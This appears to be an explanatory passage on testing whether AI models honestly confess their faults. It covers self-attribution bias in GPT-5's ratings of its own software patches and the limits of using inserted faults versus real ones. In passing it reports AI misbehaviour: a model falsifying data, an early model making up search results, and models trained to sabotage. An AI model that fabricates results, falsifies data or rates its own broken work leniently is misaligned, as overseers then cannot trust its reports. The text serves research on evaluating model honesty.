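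In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write software patches and rate how likely they were to be correct. When GPT-5 saw its patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When it rated a patch in the same conversation where it wrote the patch, the AUROC was 0.92, or 0.89 if it gave the rating in the same reply. Compared with the fresh conversation, its ratings rose mainly for broken patches.

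They then inserted GPT-5's patches into conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, as if Claude had written them. The AUROC was 0.99. A developer who relied on this kind of test would expect nearly perfect self-assessment, but the model would be noticeably worse at judging its own work in use. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, so a tester can't recreate the effect that way. Longer reasoning didn't reliably remove the effect.

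A confession always follows the model's own answer, so this bias could affect every confession. Training models to confess might reduce it, but Khullar and colleagues didn't test models trained this way. Faults that researchers insert can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model has no record of deciding to commit them. This may have happened in Li, Phuong and Tan's experiments. For both reasons, tests on faults the model actually committed are more informative.

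A tester can only use the faults that occur. Developers normally try to train out frequent, serious faults before release, which leaves mostly mild ones to test, and a model that readily admits to miscounting words may not admit to sabotage. Apollo Research saw GPT-6 Astra falsify data at a rate of 17 in 10,000 runs. At that rate, collecting 100 examples would take about 59,000 runs, and worse behaviour might be rarer still.

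Test models like those of Cooney and colleagues can fill part of this gap, since researchers can train them to misbehave seriously and then see whether they admit it. But deliberate training may not produce the same kind of lie as a fault that emerges on its own. Developers could also keep early versions of a model that misbehaved before further training corrected them. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up search results that the user couldn't check. Such faults weren't trained in deliberately, but the early version may not report them as the finished model would.

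When the only examples of a serious fault are written-in ones, a tester could estimate how misleading they are by comparing the rates of missed confessions for written-in mild faults and for the model's own mild faults. If the model fails to confess 5% of the written-in mild faults and 15% of its own, a 5% miss rate on written-in sabotage deserves little trust. The true rate might be well above 15%, because Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was stronger for bad work than for good.
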